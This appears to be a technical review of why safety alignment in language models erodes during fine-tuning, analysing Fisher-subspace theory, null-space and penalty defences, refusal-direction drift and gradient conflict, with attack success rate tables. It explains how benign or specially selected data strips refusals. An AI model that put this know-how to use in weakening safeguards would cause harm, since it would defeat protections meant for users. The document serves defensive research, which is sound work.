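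Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can start out orthogonal to the safety directions and still curve into them as training proceeds. Their theorem describes a real weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not cover a hard orthogonality constraint applied at every step. With such a constraint, the bigger danger is that the safety directions themselves rotate or that the method misidentified them.

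### How training can curve into the safety directions

Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already gives ideal answers on safety examples. For a small change Δθ to the weights, the safety it loses is then approximately

½ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix for those examples. The sensitive subspace is the span of the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues.

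A random update would hardly touch such a small subspace in a model with billions of weights, but fine-tuning follows the gradient of the task loss, g, which is far from random. Springer and colleagues show that it can cause damage under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The top d eigenvalues of F are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
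2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start of training, g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace. If P projects onto that subspace and ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, this means that ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ is at least some positive number γ.

They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

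−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms in t³ and higher

The first term avoids the sensitive subspace, but the second does not.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, where y is the safety direction. The task loss is −x − cxy and the safety loss is ½λy², so c sets how much the task gains from moving both weights together, and λ is the curvature of the safety loss. Gradient flow gives

dx/dt = 1 + cy and dy/dt = cx

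At the starting point (0, 0), the weights move only along x, which is orthogonal to the safety direction. But x soon grows to about t, so y starts to grow at the rate ct and reaches about ct²/2. The safety loss is then about

½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

With c = 1 and λ = 100, it is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times larger. Here γ = c√λ, and the general form of the law is γ²t⁴/8. (The main text of the paper includes an extra factor of λ, but the proof in its appendix does not, and the example agrees with the proof.)

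Springer and colleagues use this law to explain why refusals can seem stable and then collapse. A fourth-power curve has that shape, but it starts slowly. If the initial gradient had a component of only 0.05 along y, that direct overlap would contribute more to y than the curvature until t = 0.1. The theorem is therefore informative only after the curvature has overtaken any direct overlap and before the higher-order terms become important, so it can't be used to predict the harmful score at the end of a long training run.

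### Hard constraints and soft penalties

The theorem requires orthogonality only at the start and then lets training run freely. A hard constraint removes the forbidden component at every step:

dθ/dt = −(I − P)g

Multiplying by P gives P(dθ/dt) = 0, so the weights never move within the protected subspace. In the example, y stays at zero and x = t. The safety loss stays at zero however large c is. The constraint slows learning because moving x and y together can no longer lower the task loss. At t = 1, the task loss is −1 with the constraint and −1.81 without it.

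The theorem doesn't imply that projecting updates into a null space gives only temporary protection, though Springer and colleagues conclude this and cite GuardSpace as a defence of this type. Their conclusion would follow for a defence that only checked the first gradient, or for a projection that the optimiser partly undoes, as Adam can. Elsewhere they write more carefully that the projection must keep up with the sensitive subspace as it changes. That is a fair objection to a fixed projector, but it concerns rotation of the subspace, not the curving path in the theorem.

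Their experiments use only ordinary fine-tuning, so they do not show a null-space defence failing. The most relevant evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues. With GuardSpace's projector, their model's attack success rate stayed near the minimum for all ten epochs. Ten epochs on one task do not prove that the protection is permanent, but a defence bound to fail quickly should have shown some sign of it.

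A soft penalty falls between free training and a hard constraint. Adding μy² to the task loss changes the second equation to

dy/dt = cx − 2μy

The penalty has no effect while y is zero, so the safety loss still begins to grow with the fourth power of time. Once y has grown, the penalty limits its growth, and y settles at about cx/(2μ). With μ = 10 and the other values as before, the safety loss is about 0.0004 at t = 0.1 and 0.0028 at t = 0.2, a sevenfold increase instead of the 16-fold increase without the penalty. Later, the loss grows roughly with the square of time. A soft penalty therefore slows the damage considerably but doesn't stop it. This applies to penalties that target the safety directions, such as O-LoRA's with a safety adapter. AsFT penalises movement orthogonal to V, so it would restrain y only if y lay mostly outside the subspace of V.

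### When the safety directions rotate

Now suppose the safety loss is ½λ(y − κx²)². At the starting point it has the same curvature as before, so y is still the only sensitive direction. But the safest weights now lie on the curve y = κx², and as x grows along it, the sensitive direction rotates from (0, 1) to (−2κx, 1).

A hard constraint that keeps y at zero now causes the damage. It lets x grow to t, so the safety loss becomes ½λκ²t⁴. With κ = ½ and λ = 100, the loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, the same as in the earlier example without a constraint, even though the constraint here holds exactly.

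Free training does much better here. With c = 1, it follows the valley closely, and the safety loss at t = 0.2 is only about 0.000002. All three conditions of the theorem still hold, with the same γ as before, so they don't guarantee the fourth-power law. The proof has a gap because it leaves an error term proportional to t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term it is meant to establish. An appendix that allows for rotation requires the curvature coupling to outweigh the rotation, but the main theorem omits this condition.

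Recomputing the sensitive direction after every step would solve the problem in this example, because the weights could then move along the valley. Doing this in a large model takes a lot of computation. SafeAnchor recomputes its subspace only between domains and merges the new directions with the old ones. In the example, protecting both (0, 1) and (−0.2, 1) would leave no direction for learning. A real layer has far more dimensions, but the protected set still grows, so Guo, Wu and Yiu drop the weakest directions and acknowledge that this may discard old safety directions.

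Springer and colleagues also give a limit on how fast the subspace can rotate. Let L be the fastest rate at which F changes as the weights move, and let Λ be the gap between the smallest eigenvalue inside the subspace and the largest one outside it. After an update Δθ, the projector has changed by at most 2L‖Δθ‖/Λ. If a hard constraint has kept Δθ orthogonal to the original subspace, the part of Δθ inside the rotated subspace is therefore at most

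(2L/Λ)‖Δθ‖²

Halving the update reduces this limit to a quarter, which is a reason to restrict an update's size as well as its direction. The limit is much weaker when the eigenvalues decline smoothly, because Λ is then small. SafeAnchor, for instance, keeps enough directions to reach 90% of the eigenvalue total, and that cut-off need not fall at a clear gap.

Rotation matters less for an exact null-space constraint. Unlike the Fisher-based methods, it does not depend on a local approximation, so it keeps the model's behaviour on the recorded prompts fixed however far the weights move. But GuardSpace's constraint is probably only approximate, and no constraint of this type covers prompts whose inputs differ from the recorded ones.

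### How much safety features drift in practice

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured a related kind of rotation while training rank-8 adapters. They compared each layer's refusal direction with the original at several points over ten epochs. It drifted in all three models they tested, strongly in the deeper layers. Most of the drift occurred early, with a sharp change after one epoch.

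The refusal direction lies in activation space, so its drift is not direct evidence of how the Fisher matrix rotates. But the drift is a reason to doubt any method that identifies safety features once and relies on the fine-tuned model using the same ones.

Du and colleagues then added a soft penalty to keep these features in place. It applies to any change in the size of the activation along the original refusal direction, at every token of the training answers. They tried a weak penalty throughout training, and a stronger one for only the first few epochs. Each cell gives the average attack success rate over six sets of harmful prompts, then accuracy on reasoning problems.

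| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | Weak penalty throughout | Strong penalty early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1%, 41.6% | 61.2%, 66.0% | 28.8%, 66.2% | 20.5%, 66.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7%, 73.6% | 71.3%, 76.6% | 62.7%, 76.4% | 37.9%, 77.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9%, 63.4% | 69.1%, 75.0% | 36.3%, 74.8% | 33.5%, 75.6% |

The penalty reduced the drift and the attack success rate with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that drift contributes to the damage, though the models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the early penalty lowered the attack success rates further, to between 9.2% and 17.6%. On Llama-2, the rate was 12.9% with both the penalty and the safety examples, and 35.3% with the safety examples alone.

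The success of the early penalty fits poorly with the idea that damage starts slowly and accelerates. If the training path kept curving towards the safety directions, removing the penalty partway through should have undone much of its benefit. However, one epoch covered more than 16,000 examples, so the short period that the fourth-power law describes may have ended before the first measurement. Du and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that high initial training loss causes large updates.

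In some models, the features may disappear rather than just rotate. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which are classifiers that screen the prompts and responses of other AI systems. After fine-tuning on benign data, one of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and it lost the boundary between its representations of harmful and harmless prompts. A subspace computed from the original model would still show what to restore, but it would be little help in understanding how the fine-tuned model worked.

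### Whether overlap predicts harm

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. To check that sensitivity is low-rank, they computed gradients for 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and formed the Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. Its eigenvalues fell steeply. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so part of the low-rank structure comes from the small sample.

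They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each update:

sᵀFs

where s is the compressed weight change. Apart from the compression, this is twice the safety loss that the Fisher approximation predicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded responses to 520 harmful prompts, and the table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Full, Qwen3 | Full, LLaMA-3.2 | Adapter, Qwen3 | Adapter, LLaMA-3.2 |
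|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
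| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the overlap score generally separated dangerous data from safe data. The bad advice scored about as high as the openly harmful answers, and the ordinary datasets scored lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which scored in the harmless range but did serious damage.

With adapters, the score did not clearly track harmfulness, which is a serious limitation for the methods discussed here. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters add strong new directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable. This is plausible and would be a problem for any Fisher subspace computed before training. They also suggest that adapters need a second-order analysis because their training path curves more. This is less convincing, because the score uses the final weight change, which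 already includes any movement caused by curvature.

The adapter results also contradict the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, though it often did in these tests. LLaMA-3.2's harmfulness score was 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries and after training on GSM8K, slightly below its starting score.

These experiments do not test the fourth-power law, because they do not measure how safety loss grows over time. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues use the same Fisher approximation in *The Geometry of Forgetting* and derive a quadratic law for how alignment erodes over successive adaptation steps. The two laws are compatible. Safety loss grows with the square of the distance moved in a sensitive direction. If each new task moves the weights by the same amount in that direction, the loss after N tasks is N² times the loss after one. In the theorem, the distance grows as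 t², so the loss grows as t⁴.

Batra and colleagues report that their predictions explained 99.1% of the variation in measured degradation across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B. This strongly supports using the Fisher matrix to predict harm, although it concerns the total damage, not how the damage developed during training.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* provides some evidence that curvature matters in real training. In its experiments, Pythia-70M, a very small language model, was fine-tuned and then trained on pretraining data again. The second-order part of the change in the fine-tuning loss was more important when the fine-tuning data had been more concentrated. A first-order check may therefore be least reliable for narrow fine-tuning, but these experiments did not measure refusals.

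### Safety loss without gradient conflict

Another explanation for the damage is gradient conflict, in which some training examples push the weights directly against safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 100 Alpaca examples chosen in different ways. They used two published ranking methods, the first of which compares each example's gradient with the gradient from openly harmful data. They also tested versions of the model with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives attack success rates.

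| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflicting, first ranking | Least conflicting, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the rate was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for the other two. Guo and colleagues state that the most conflicting examples broke safety to a comparable degree, but they give no figures for that subset. Choosing the least conflicting examples usually helped, by almost 29 points in one case, but made the result worse in another. The degree of conflict therefore affects how much safety is lost, but choosing examples with little conflict does not prevent the loss.

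They also measured how the Fisher matrix changed. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, safety curvature continued to fall in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. The largest Fisher eigenvalue for the final layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold, while the equivalent rise on science questions was only 1.2-fold. Safety geometry can thus change a great deal after very little training, so a subspace computed beforehand may give these late layers the wrong weight.

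The increase in curvature might result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues computed curvature from the gradients of refusal answers, and these gradients grow as refusals become less likely. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, so it grows ninefold if p falls from 0.99 to 0.97. But this would tend to raise the gradients in every layer, so it doesn't explain why curvature fell in the middle of the model.

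Their test of copying the final layer's activations is weaker evidence that this layer is responsible. Almost no computation happens between those activations and the choice of the next word, so the copy would restore most of the preference for refusing even if the damage had occurred much earlier. Du and colleagues' adapters changed only attention matrices, and their models still lost most of their refusals, so constraining only the late MLP matrices would probably not be enough.

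These findings are evidence against using initial gradients to filter the training data once, before fine-tuning. They are less relevant to methods that check for conflict at every step. For example, *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) corrects conflicting task gradients as A-GEM does, and also adds some of the safety gradient to the update.

In the first two-weight example, such a method reacts slightly late. At y = 0 the safety gradient is zero, so there is no conflict yet. With a step size of 0.01, y reaches 0.0001 on the second step. The gradients then conflict, and the method stops y from growing. The safety loss stays negligible, whereas it would have kept growing under a filter that checked only the first gradient.

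The signal is much noisier in a real model. Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the largest Fisher eigenvalues by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Since these eigenvalues are averages of squared gradients, the safety gradients along those directions shrank about tenfold. The signal for a conflict check is therefore weakest while the model is still safe, and a small batch of safety examples could easily give the wrong sign. A subspace constraint avoids this problem by removing the protected component whether or not the gradients conflict.

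Conflicts between the safety and task gradients may not be necessary for damage, but *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports them in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Its method picks one of the two gradients at random and removes the part that opposes the other. When it corrects the safety gradient, the task gradient keeps its harmful component for that step. The random choice avoids favouring safety over the task, but it gives up the orthogonality that would protect refusals.

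Repair may be easier than perfect prevention when the data is benign. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. A developer who uses a fixed constraint could test refusals during training and make small repairs if the constraint stops working.
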